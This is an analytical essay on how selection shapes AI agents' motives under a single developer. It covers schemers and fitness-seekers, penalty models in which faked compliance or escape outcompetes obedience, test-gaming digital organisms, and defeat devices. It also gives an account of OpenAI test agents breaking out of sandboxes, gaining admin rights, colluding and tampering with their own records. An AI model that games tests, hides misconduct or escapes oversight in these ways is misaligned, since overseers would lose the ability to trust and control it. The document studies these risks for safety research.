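Whether selection favours resource acquisition therefore depends on mundane choices about scoring and budgets. A sole developer has a good reason to get these right, because its own agents are wasting its limited compute. It can also meter compute precisely. Access rights and outside accounts are harder to value, and an agent that collects passwords it doesn't need may not add to any expense in the developer's budget.

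### Following an action to its later influence

The traits discussed so far are fixed habits. More capable agents may have something closer to motives, which lead to different actions in different circumstances. The *behavioral selection model*, from December 2025, is a method for working out which motives selection favours. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the AI that influence what it does in particular contexts. To estimate how strongly selection favours a pattern, one identifies the actions it would lead to, then traces their consequences through a causal diagram to the pattern's own influence on the AI's behaviour after deployment.

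Suppose a coding agent is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward on each problem is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI trained to predict what people would approve of. One of the tests is faulty, and the agent writes code designed to get past it. Passing the test raises the reward, so the training program strengthens the computations that led the agent to write that code, which gives them more influence over the model that the developer deploys. An agent that cared only about writing correct code would have received less reward at that step, and its concern for correctness would have lost influence.

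Selection can also favour a motive even if the agent doesn't want to be selected. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where the developer records rewards. If it edits the file, the number rises but training doesn't change, so selection doesn't favour the motive. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass tests, which raises both the logged number and the reward that training uses, so the motive spreads. Selection favours wanting anything that reliably goes along with being selected, and what goes along with it depends partly on what the agent can do.

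In the model, three broad kinds of motive can reach the maximum score. A *fitness-seeker* wants influence after deployment for its own sake, or wants something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. A *schemer* wants something else, such as a particular state of the world decades from now, and seeks selection because a deployed AI has more chances to bring it about. The third kind is a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one setting and flattering users in another, which together happen to cover what training rewards.

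An agent that wants reward, a schemer that wants lasting influence, and an agent with a mixture of drives would all behave much the same in training. Developers can distinguish the first two by credibly offering a high reward for a harmful act. The agent that wants reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while the schemer declines to avoid revealing its aims. Once deployed, the schemer would probably seek long-term power, because power is useful for almost any distant goal, but the agent with a mixture of drives might not.

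Resource acquisition can be either a cause or a consequence of selection. Gathering resources during a coding task may help an agent earn reward, in which case training reinforces it as one drive among several. Long-term power is a consequence of selection, something that a model could obtain once deployed. An agent caught hoarding compute might have either motive. The developer could remove a habit learned from reward by changing the score, but an agent scheming for long-term power might respond to the new score by hoarding less until a better opportunity came along.

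All three kinds score equally well, so selection can't determine which one a developer will get, and other considerations point in different directions. Scheming would serve any of the many possible long-term goals, which some people take as a reason to expect schemers. Critics reply that the number of such goals means little without knowing which ones a neural network learns easily. Training may also favour drives that take less reasoning to act on. Models also fall far short of the maximum score. Many current ones probably finish training without ever trying certain cheats that the reward would have favoured, so they stay closer to what they learned from human text.

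A later clarification adds the more serious caveat that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection. An AI that deliberates about its own aims may revise them in ways that no reward shaped, and this could be the main cause of advanced AIs' motivations. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection among our ancestors, and something similar could happen among agents that exchange messages and keep memories for months. The model is more reliable for the near future than for a future with such agents.

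None of the causal links in the coding example involve a competitor. Faulty tests, a reward model that gives flattery high scores and a training program that strengthens whatever scored well would have the same effects if the developer were the only AI company in the world. Without rivals, the developer would have more time to find the faulty tests, but it would still have to want to look for them.

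### What a task-only sandbox favours

The next step is to ask what happens when agents selected under one set of rewards move to another. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, every copy in a lineage faces the same situation and takes either the task action or the conduct action. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action leave a fixed number of new copies, and the others leave none.

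Suppose that the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and conduct in the other 20 per cent. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, since it then succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the lineage this is disastrous, because all of its copies disappear together the first time conduct counts, on average after five generations. If a share $f$ of the copies takes the task action and each successful copy leaves $m$ new ones, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

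$$\log m + 0.8 \log f + 0.2 \log(1-f)$$

which is highest at $f = 0.8$. The best lineage splits its copies 80 to 20, even though a copy that follows this mixture succeeds only 68 per cent of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). The division works like a spread of investments. A lineage that sends 90 per cent of its copies to the task does a little better in most generations, but after 100 generations it will typically be about 1 per cent of the size of the lineage that sends 80.

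If the agents run in a sandbox, a closed environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether they completed the task, the lineage that always pursues the task grows fastest. Any copy that holds back to respect a rule adds nothing to its lineage's growth. This happens whatever objectives the designers built in, because selection acts only on what the agents do. When the developer moves the fastest-growing lineage to an environment where conduct sometimes counts, it dies out in the first generation where conduct does count. A high sandbox score is therefore very weak evidence of how an agent will behave afterwards.

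The extinction should give a sole developer little comfort, because it assumes that all copies face the same verdict at the same moment, as they might if the company halted everything for an audit and deleted every agent that had broken a rule. If supervisors instead judge each agent's job separately, with the same 80 to 20 odds, a lineage that always chooses the task grows by a factor of $0.8m$ per generation and the mixed lineage by only $0.68m$, so the single-minded lineage wins. When half of the risk is common to all copies, Brennan and colleagues find that the best share for the task is 88 per cent. Everyday supervision is probably closer to independent judgements than to a company-wide audit. A developer can also restart a deleted lineage from a saved file, so its extinction need not be permanent.

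Giving the agents a second objective helps less than it seems to. If the designers combine the value of the task and the importance of the rule with fixed weights, and the weight on the task isn't zero, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even one that people never want broken. In a simulated environment with 144 situations, agents with the best fixed weights were more likely than not to break one such rule once the value of the task passed 3.4 on the model's scale.

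An agent that learns separately for each situation how often people reward the task does not have this drawback, and gradually comes to match human judgements. Brennan and colleagues call this *socialization*. It wears off if the agent returns to a task-only sandbox. After 100 encounters with a rule that people always uphold, it takes 100 sandbox encounters before half of the copies break the rule. If the developer checks one copy at a time, a first violation becomes more likely than not after only 12 sandbox encounters. After 1,000 encounters with the rule, these figures are 1,000 and 37.

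A large population makes those first violations arrive much sooner. In this model, an agent that starts out undecided and then has 1,000 lessons in obeying a rule still breaks it with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Roughly ten of 10,000 such agents would therefore break the rule at their next encounter with it, before the sandbox has had any effect. Little harm is done if the developer catches and deletes those ten, but if they score well and the developer copies them, they become the starting share in the earlier calculation, at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

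The alternative is to build in a rule that experience cannot change. This is the only option in the model that guarantees no violations, but if the rule is mistaken and people want the forbidden action in 5 per cent of cases, the lineage that can never take it dies out after 20 encounters on average. Brennan and colleagues conclude that developers should forbid actions outright where they are sure of the rule, and otherwise let agents learn from people.

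They also trained small neural networks on the same choices. A network that learned to predict which action people would reward, and kept training on its whole history, resisted the sandbox about as well as the theory predicts. It broke the rules 12 per cent of the time after roughly 21 sandbox encounters per situation. Networks of the same kind that learned only from the latest example broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four encounters. This supports the idea that retained experience protects good conduct, at least in networks with two inputs and one decision. It is not yet known whether language models behave the same way, and the paper proposes an experiment to test this.

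The theory is a good guide to open rule-breaking under a bad score, but it has a large gap on oversight evasion. It assumes that the environment correctly observes what each copy did, and it leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators. An agent that breaks the rule while appearing to follow it would collect both rewards, and nothing in the 80/20 example applies to it.

### Whether a breeder can select for docility

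If the developer's rewards determine which traits spread, the obvious response is to reward good behaviour. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, make the best-developed case that this can work. They accept that AI systems can meet the three conditions for selection but deny that meeting them leads to selfishness. They argue that Hendrycks started from a minimal definition of natural selection that also covers breeding, then drew conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants survive.

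Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. People bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and dogs that attacked humans were often killed or at least kept from reproducing. Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction here produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction, and by that standard AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. They do not claim that domesticated systems are safe, because an army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as some people have bred dogs to be vicious.

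Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, applies the same reasoning to the Darwin Gödel Machine, because humans chose the benchmarks that determine which of its agents reproduce. He is right that humans set the score. But the agent that removed the markers for fake tool use got a perfect score, which shows that people can choose a test without controlling what it rewards.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals gives false reassurance. Farmers mostly selected for traits such as milk yield or coat colour, which don't affect their control over which animals breed. Developers select for cognitive ability. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape their control. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness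 and controllability worsens the problem of rare failures that behavioural tests miss.

Selection may fail to remove a dangerous trait if the failures it causes are rare. Suppose that an agent does something disastrous once in every 100,000 jobs. A developer that tests it on 3,000 jobs has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If 10,000 such agents then do 100 jobs a day each, the failure happens about ten times a day. Because a failure that rare hardly affects the average score, selection would leave the trait roughly as common as before unless it came with something useful.

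In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that selectors will probably see only behaviour and that this carries some risk, but argues that breeders always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by how the dogs acted, knowing nothing about genetics or embryology. Boudry and Friederich had already conceded in their paper that such breeding sometimes goes wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. But behaving well only when it expects a test makes an agent more likely to pass, whereas being poisonous does not help a potato pass inspection. This is a reason to think that breeding by behaviour is less reliable for agents than it was for crops.

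Boudry uses chess computers to argue against the supposed trade-off between usefulness and control. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now far outplay every human without being any harder to control. The example shows that ability need not bring a desire to dominate, but it is weaker evidence about agents that write code, handle passwords and read about their own overseers, because the skills developers select for in those jobs overlap with the skills needed to evade the developers' control.

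In terms of the Price equation, the two sides disagree about the covariance between capability and controllability. If more capable variants are on average no harder to control, selecting for capability does not reduce controllability. If they are harder to control, every round of selection for capability reduces controllability, unless the developer gives controllability enough weight in its score to compensate. Müller and colleagues assert the second case more than they demonstrate it. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a model's capability did not predict its propensity to cheat, which is evidence against an automatic link. But that finding does not show how well more capable models would hide their cheating.

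Boudry and Friederich's reply to the problem of deception is weaker than the rest of their case. The problem is that an agent might understand what its breeders want and fake it. They answer that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. They add that for evolution to be responsible, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers effectively countering it. The charge of circularity works against an agent that schemes, but not against one that has no wish to deceive and leaves failed steps out of its reports only because short reports take less time. If reviewers approve short reports more often, that agent leaves more copies, and the habit can grow over later generations.

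When agents share a permanent memory, whether a misleading report gets past the reviewer can affect how many later agents inherit the method behind it. Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That is roughly right for a chatbot with fixed weights and no memory, but wrong for agents that share a permanent memory.

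Müller and colleagues objected, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that the case for domestication presumes central control over copying, while in reality users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which systems spread. A single developer is assumed to have that control, at least at the start, so the objection no longer applies. But the same assumption weakens Boudry and Friederich's historical evidence that selection can make a technology safer, which comes from nuclear power and aviation. Airline passengers could choose a safer airline, and regulators and courts could punish a careless one. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed failures in Pan Am's security, the settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. A sole AI developer has no customers who can leave for a competitor, so the pressure to make agents docile has to come from its own management or from a government strong enough to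 impose it.

Boudry and Friederich have shown that selection does not lead to selfishness by default, and that a breeder who can see a trait and cares about it can select for or against it. Müller and colleagues have given good reasons to doubt that developers will see everything that matters, but have not shown that selecting for ability necessarily selects for disobedience. The developer can control selection on compute use because it can meter compute and charge for it. Oversight evasion is harder to select against, because an agent that hides its misconduct well looks docile, and the developer copies it for that reason.

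## Testing whether checks and penalties favour obedience or concealment

An owner with complete control of a population can still fail to breed out a trait. In the early 2000s the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. The programs ran in Avida, software that researchers at Michigan State University use to study evolution. Each program, or "organism", is a short list of instructions that copies itself, with occasional random errors. Avida runs programs faster if they also perform certain calculations on numbers it supplies, so those programs leave more copies. Ofria had no competitor to keep up with, and he told the magazine Discover (2005) that in Avida "you have full knowledge of everything and can control anything you want", except that he couldn't get the organisms to stop adapting.

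### Avida and Tierra

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Ofria on how digital organisms withstand frequent mutations. To exclude the separate effect of faster copying, he set the system to pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds should then never have risen, but after staying level for a while they began to climb.

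This happened because Ofria had supplied the same numbers in every test. Some mutants stopped copying themselves whenever they received those numbers, so they looked harmless in the test. In the main population, where the numbers varied, they copied themselves faster than their parents. None of these programs could reason about tests. The system had deleted the fast mutants that ran normally during the test, so the fast mutants that survived were those that stopped copying when tested.

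Ofria then drew the test numbers from the same random distribution as those in the main population, so that no program could tell the two apart. This helped, but speeds still rose because programs evolved that performed the useful calculations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing its test, and afterwards it ran faster on average than its ancestors. Its exact copies also ran faster, and they were not tested because they contained no new mutation.

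Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, while it was running, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. As the previous section's arithmetic showed, a single test that half of the offenders pass only halves the number of lineages that start to spread, while a much weaker check can stop them all if it runs in every round. A developer that tests each new version thoroughly once and then runs thousands of copies for months is using something like Ofria's second arrangement.

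Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built in 1990, was an ecosystem rather than a breeder's population like Avida with Ofria's test, although it too had a single owner. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how Ray started it with one self-copying program of 80 instructions and set no standard for what should survive. When about 375 copies had filled the memory, the system began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Programs could not overwrite one another's code, but they could run it. Parasites usually appeared early in a run. A change to a single bit could lead to a program of only 45 instructions that had no copying routine and reproduced by running a neighbour's. Programs that resisted the parasites evolved next, then parasites that overcame the resistance, and then programs that used the parasites' processor time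 to copy themselves.

Language-model agents differ from the programs in these experiments in several ways. Avida's organisms could make tens of thousands of copies within minutes, but they needed many generations of random mutation to respond to a test. Agents go through far fewer generations, but a language model can recognise a test by reading it, without any selection. Agents also start with habits learned from human text and from training, and some of those habits favour honesty. Ofria was deleting organisms for the same trait that made them spread, so any way past the test was sure to be an advantage. By contrast, a rule that agents must run a safety check works against selection only to the extent that skipping the check gets an agent copied more.

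Containment also differs. The microbiologist Richard Lenski told Discover that Avida acts as its own quarantine because its organisms can exist only in its programming language. AI agents, by contrast, work with ordinary software on ordinary computers.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often checks fail in this way. It also contains evidence that a persistent breeder can get the behaviour they want. When researchers evolved programs to repair faulty software and limited their processor time, some of the programs slept forever, because sleeping used no processor time. The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour, much as Ofria got his fix.

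### A penalty can be too weak or too strong

Deletion was the only penalty in Ofria's experiment. A developer can also give offenders fewer new copies, less compute or less further training, so it has to decide how severe the penalty should be. Lo and Zhao work out which behaviour spreads at each level of severity in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). Most of their paper is about AI that depends on human help to recover from failures, but their penalty model leaves that help out. Unlike the model of Brennan and colleagues, it allows for mistakes by evaluators.

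In each round, an agent that puts all its resources into its own copying leaves $m$ copies if nobody penalises it. An agent that serves people spends some of those resources on them and so leaves a share $c$ fewer copies. Humans evaluate every agent, and any agent they judge to be self-directed loses a share $\pi$ of its copies. They misjudge an agent with probability $\epsilon$. Each agent belongs to one of four types, which its copies inherit:

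| Type | Behaviour | Copies per round |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Puts everything into its own copying and makes no attempt to hide it | $m[1-(1-\epsilon)\pi]$ |
| Compliant | Serves people, at cost $c$ | $m(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi)$ |
| Display | Remains self-directed but appears compliant, at cost $c_D$ | $m(1-c_D)$ |
| Escape | Copies itself outside the channels that humans control, at cost $c_E$ | $m(1-c_E)$ |

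The penalty affects self-directed agents unless the evaluators make a mistake, and compliant agents only if the evaluators make one. It never affects the other two types. The type that leaves the most copies eventually takes over the population.

Compliant agents leave more copies than openly self-directed ones if $(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi) > 1-(1-\epsilon)\pi$. Solving for the penalty gives a lower bound:

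$$\pi > \pi_L = \frac{c}{1-2\epsilon+c\epsilon}$$

If the evaluators never make mistakes, the condition becomes $\pi > c$, so the penalty only has to exceed what an agent loses by obeying. Mistakes raise the bound because some offenders escape the penalty and some obedient agents lose copies.

There is an upper bound as well. Making the penalty stronger takes more copies from obedient agents that the evaluators misjudge and none from agents that use display or escape. Compliant agents leave more copies than both only if

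$$\pi < \pi_U = \frac{\min(c_D, c_E)-c}{\epsilon(1-c)}$$

In Lo and Zhao's worked case, the costs are 0.10 for compliance, 0.15 for display and 0.20 for escape, and the error rate is 0.10. The lower bound is then $0.10/0.81 \approx 0.123$, and the upper bound is $0.05/0.09 \approx 0.556$. The next table shows how many copies each type leaves, as a share of $m$, at three penalties.

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
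|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

A developer that set the penalty at 0.9 would probably think it was working, because evaluators would flag a smaller share of agents even as display spread. Suppose that 100 of its 10,000 agents are openly self-directed, 100 use display and the rest comply. With nightly copying, the openly self-directed agents are gone after about four nights. The display agents gain less than 4 per cent a night on the compliant ones and become as numerous after about four months. During that time the share of agents that evaluators flag falls from about 11 per cent to 5 per cent, because evaluators flag a tenth of the compliant agents and none of the display agents.

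OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported a related result in real models, where penalising visible signs of misbehaviour during training failed to stop most of it and led the models to hide their intent.

### How the bounds move

The workable range of penalties depends heavily on the error rate and on the two costs.

| Change to the worked case | Lower bound | Upper bound | Penalties that favour compliance |
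|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.123 | 0.556 | 0.123 to 0.556 |
| Error rate 0.05 | 0.110 | 1.11 | All above 0.110 |
| Error rate 0.20 | 0.161 | 0.278 | 0.161 to 0.278 |
| Display costs 0.11 | 0.123 | 0.111 | None |
| Display costs 0.11 and error rate 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.222 | 0.110 to 0.222 |
| Compliance costs 0.05 | 0.062 | 1.05 | All above 0.062 |

An agent can't lose more than all of its copies, so an upper bound above 1 on the penalty means that no penalty is too strong. In the worked case, halving either the error rate or what agents lose by complying raises the bound above 1. The developer could then delete every agent that its evaluators flag, including honest ones, and compliance would still spread.

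If display costs only 0.11, no penalty makes compliance win. Open self-direction wins at penalties below about 0.122, and display wins at higher ones. More generally, if looking obedient costs less than being obedient, compliance can't win at any penalty in this model, even if the evaluators never misjudge an honest agent. This is a realistic worry for many kinds of work. For example, a safety check may take an hour, while falsely reporting that it was done takes a minute. Faking is much less attractive when anyone can easily verify the result, as with a calculation that a second program can repeat.

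Lo and Zhao use one error rate for two mistakes, penalising an obedient agent and letting a self-directed one go. The upper bound on the penalties that favour obedience depends only on the rate of the first mistake. If evaluators wrongly penalise 2 per cent of obedient agents and miss 18 per cent of openly self-directed ones, every penalty above 0.125 favours obedience. If they wrongly penalise 18 per cent and miss 2 per cent, only penalties between 0.122 and 0.309 do. A developer worried about concealment might therefore do better with lenient evaluators than with suspicious ones, provided that display is as hard to detect as the model assumes.

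### When display sometimes fails

The weakest part of the model is Lo and Zhao's assumption that display always gets past the evaluators, which no real method of concealment is likely to do. If evaluators detect a share $q$ of the display agents in each round and apply the usual penalty, display agents leave $m(1-c_D)(1-q\pi)$ copies. In the worked case, detecting 5 per cent of them is enough to remove the upper bound. Even at a penalty of 1, compliant agents then leave $0.81m$ copies and display agents about $0.808m$. If $c_D$ is 0.11, evaluators have to detect about 9 per cent to remove the bound.

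Once evaluators penalise display agents somewhat more often than honest ones, stronger penalties help compliance again. Suppose display lowers an agent's payoff by only 0.02 and evaluators detect a fifth of it. Compliance then wins only if the penalty is above about 0.76, a level at which display would have won in Lo and Zhao's version. Severe penalties therefore favour concealment mostly when evaluators almost never detect it.

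The share of display agents that evaluators detect may fall over time. Some will be harder to detect than others, and if the difference is heritable, those agents will leave more copies. At a penalty of 0.9, a lineage that evaluators never detect gains about 4.7 per cent a round on one that they detect 5 per cent of the time, and it also outgrows the compliant agents. Selection could therefore produce perfect display even if no agent starts with it. Something similar happened with Avida's organisms, and the developer would have to keep improving its checks, as Ofria did.

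A second assumption favours a sole developer. In Lo and Zhao's model, display fools the evaluators who decide on deployment but not the observers who later decide which systems deserve help. If those observers can tell the difference, a developer that employs both groups could let the observers decide on copying too. It could start only a few copies of a promising agent, wait some weeks for evidence from real work, and then expand or delete the whole lineage. A firm in a race might not be able to wait that long.

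The developer also has more influence over the costs than the formulas suggest. It can give agents credit for the time that safety checks take, which lowers the cost of compliance. It owns all the hardware, so it can also raise the cost of escape, but this wouldn't widen the range in the worked case because display already has a lower cost than escape. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not numerical forecasts. Nobody has measured the cost of display for a working agent, and that number affects the result more than almost any other.

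### When the penalties stop

A sole developer might relax its checks because fewer agents are being flagged and reviewers are expensive. Lo and Zhao find that if penalties end and nothing else rewards compliance, compliant agents lose ground to self-directed ones in every round. If compliance carries a 5 per cent disadvantage per round, the ratio of compliant to self-directed agents falls to about 8 per cent of its starting level after 50 rounds ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$), or about seven weeks if agents are copied nightly.

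If agents that only appeared obedient had won out while the penalties applied, the change would be faster, because they would only have to stop keeping up the appearance. Lo and Zhao compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop, but their version doesn't require any agent to plan it.

A period of strict enforcement could have a lasting effect if it removed every self-directed agent, because selection can't bring back a type that has died out. In a real population, however, new prompts, memories and model versions keep appearing, and any of them could reintroduce self-direction.

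Good behaviour can survive selection against it if losing it would also damage something that agents need. In experiments with Aevol, another digital evolution system that Lehman and colleagues describe, organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours. At first, the researchers made secretion only slightly harmful to an organism's own fitness. Once secretion had evolved, they made it more harmful. Most populations soon stopped secreting, but some kept doing so every time the researchers repeated the second stage. In those populations, the genes for secretion overlapped with genes for essential metabolism, so most mutations that removed one also damaged the other. An agent's honesty would be protected in a similar way if it depended on the same parts of the model as the agent's competence. It is unknown whether developers can produce such agents on purpose.

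### Better evaluators and changing tests

The penalty model has four fixed types and an evaluator whose accuracy never changes. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a larger variety of traits and lets the tests change. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has an alignment signal (how much it helps the model on a test) and a true value (how much good or harm it does in the world). Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. Models that score well on the tests are more likely to be parents of the next generation, and true value has no direct effect on which models reproduce. The simulation has five levels of increasing complexity, with 50 runs for each setting.

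In the simplest level, the most important number is the correlation $\rho$ between signal and true value, which represents how good the test is. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the usual constant, not the penalty. This gives 25 per cent for a test unrelated to true value, about 10 per cent for $\rho = 0.8$ and zero for a perfect test. After selection with the unrelated test, the share was about 35 per cent. Selection had removed many of the beliefs that looked bad, and about half of those that looked good were harmful.

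Changing how strongly test scores affected copying made little difference to the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19 and 21 per cent across the whole range of selection strengths. Eicher's simulation and the penalty model are mathematically very different, but both suggest that a developer gains more from judging its agents accurately than from treating the failures more harshly.

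In later levels, beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. The average signal was the same for benign and deceptive beliefs and lower for neutral ones. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs made up about 32 per cent at the end. When it supplied half, they made up 55 per cent at the end.

The rise from 0.1 to 0.32 overstates the increase in deceptive beliefs, because the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the second is the share of all beliefs with a positive signal and a negative true value, including some from other clusters. By the second measure, the starting share was already above 0.1. Much of the increase would also occur without any preference for deception, since selection on the signal removes neutral beliefs and leaves the benign and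 deceptive ones, which look equally good.

Random mutation added variation for selection to act on. Under the strongest selection, the average test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But with mutation, the models' average true value fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

Eicher then tried several remedies against a baseline without them:

| Remedy | Test score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
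|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs | No clear change | Down 0.060 | No clear change reported |
| Evaluators that improve over time | Down 0.101 | Up 0.048 (borderline) | Down 4.4 percentage points |
| Both, with mutation | No clear change | Up 0.122 | Down 8.7 percentage points |

Only the combination of better evaluators, changing tests and mutation reduced deceptive beliefs without lowering test scores. Eicher suggests that mutation supplies new variants, the changing tests put selection pressure on the deceptive ones, and the improving evaluators keep that pressure on the right trait. This is plausible, but Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are needed. Better evaluators alone also reduced deception but lowered test scores, which a sole developer might accept because it has no rivals.

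The evaluators improved because Eicher programmed the correlation between signal and true value to rise, so the simulation doesn't show whether real evaluators would keep up with real agents. Its beliefs also can't recognise a test. They are deceptive only in that they score well and do harm, as a sales method might if it raised revenue by misleading customers. The result supports the general point that selection on a poor measure keeps bad traits that look good, but it is weaker evidence about agents that behave differently when watched.

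### Selection for passing tests

Real developers select their models partly by testing. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which the previous section used to explain how training rewards motives, also considers what happens when a company tests a trained model, rejects it if the results are bad and trains again. Many bad motives are then under conflicting pressures, because cheating may earn a model reward in training but counts against it in a test designed to reveal cheating. Ideally, repeated testing leaves models with the motives the developer intended.

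The exceptions are models that aim to be deployed, because failing a test would prevent that. If the developer can't identify them, each round of testing removes more honest models along with those that cheat clumsily. A company that keeps adjusting its training until the test results look good may also teach the model to behave well in tests, or to recognise them. According to the article, this seems to have happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

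Good test results are therefore hard to interpret. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model showed almost no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, but internal analyses found that it frequently recognised that it was being evaluated. OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute have responded by making tests more realistic. However, recognising a test does not prove that a model would behave worse outside one.

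*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) offers a way to tell the cases apart. In car-emissions law, a defeat device is a component that detects an official test and changes how the engine runs, as in the Volkswagen diesels that regulators exposed in 2015. An AI system meets Ferrara's definition if something in its input distinguishes tests from real use, its behaviour depends on that signal without anyone disclosing it, and it does better in tests as a result. A model that openly refuses a request because the request looks like a test doesn't meet the definition, and neither does one that merely performs worse on unfamiliar tasks. Ofria's organisms do meet it, although they had no intentions and nobody designed them to behave this way.

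Ferrara argues that such devices have already emerged in leading models through ordinary training. The evidence comes from separate studies of individual models, most of them published in 2024 and 2025. In one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, could tell tests from real use much better than chance. Given one example of each, it would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. Models can recognise tests, and some behave differently when they do, which suggests that selection would have something to act on. The studies don't show that selection among a developer's agents has made this behaviour more common.

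Researchers at West Virginia University first documented the Volkswagen discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. A sole AI developer could compare ordinary behaviour with test results very thoroughly, because it holds the records of all its agents' work. Ferrara proposes a more active version, in which testers change one cue at a time, such as who seems to be asking, and look for sudden changes in behaviour. Models might eventually learn to recognise these probes too. Ferrara considers this inevitable but has not shown it happening. Ofria's last check avoided this problem by measuring organisms in the population where they normally ran, so there was no separate test for them to detect.

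## Examining a real case: OpenAI's agents in summer 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. All of the agents belonged to OpenAI, so the incident is useful evidence about what can happen among a single developer's agents. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, with a summary in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs the central week of the incident.

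### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, and it intended most of them to work alone. But the sandboxes shared an internal server, Artifactory, from which agents could download software packages. On 12 May, an agent in training couldn't do its task because a file was missing, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a weakness in the server to reach the internet without permission. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity, but the agents continued.

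On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. A security alert the next day led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test run could continue. The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of the response still did not realise that agents had been communicating with one another.

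The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the problems cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the problems, some with enough budget to run for days. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible problem found a new way to post messages on the rebuilt server and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

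Agents with impossible problems were the main users of the board. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the board came from those 198. Per problem, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the rest. Whether an agent joined the board therefore depended heavily on which problem it happened to get, which is not a trait it could pass on.

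Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag without solving the problem. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so a calculated flag would have passed, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round the check they expected. Some altered parts of the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale tampering of this kind in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

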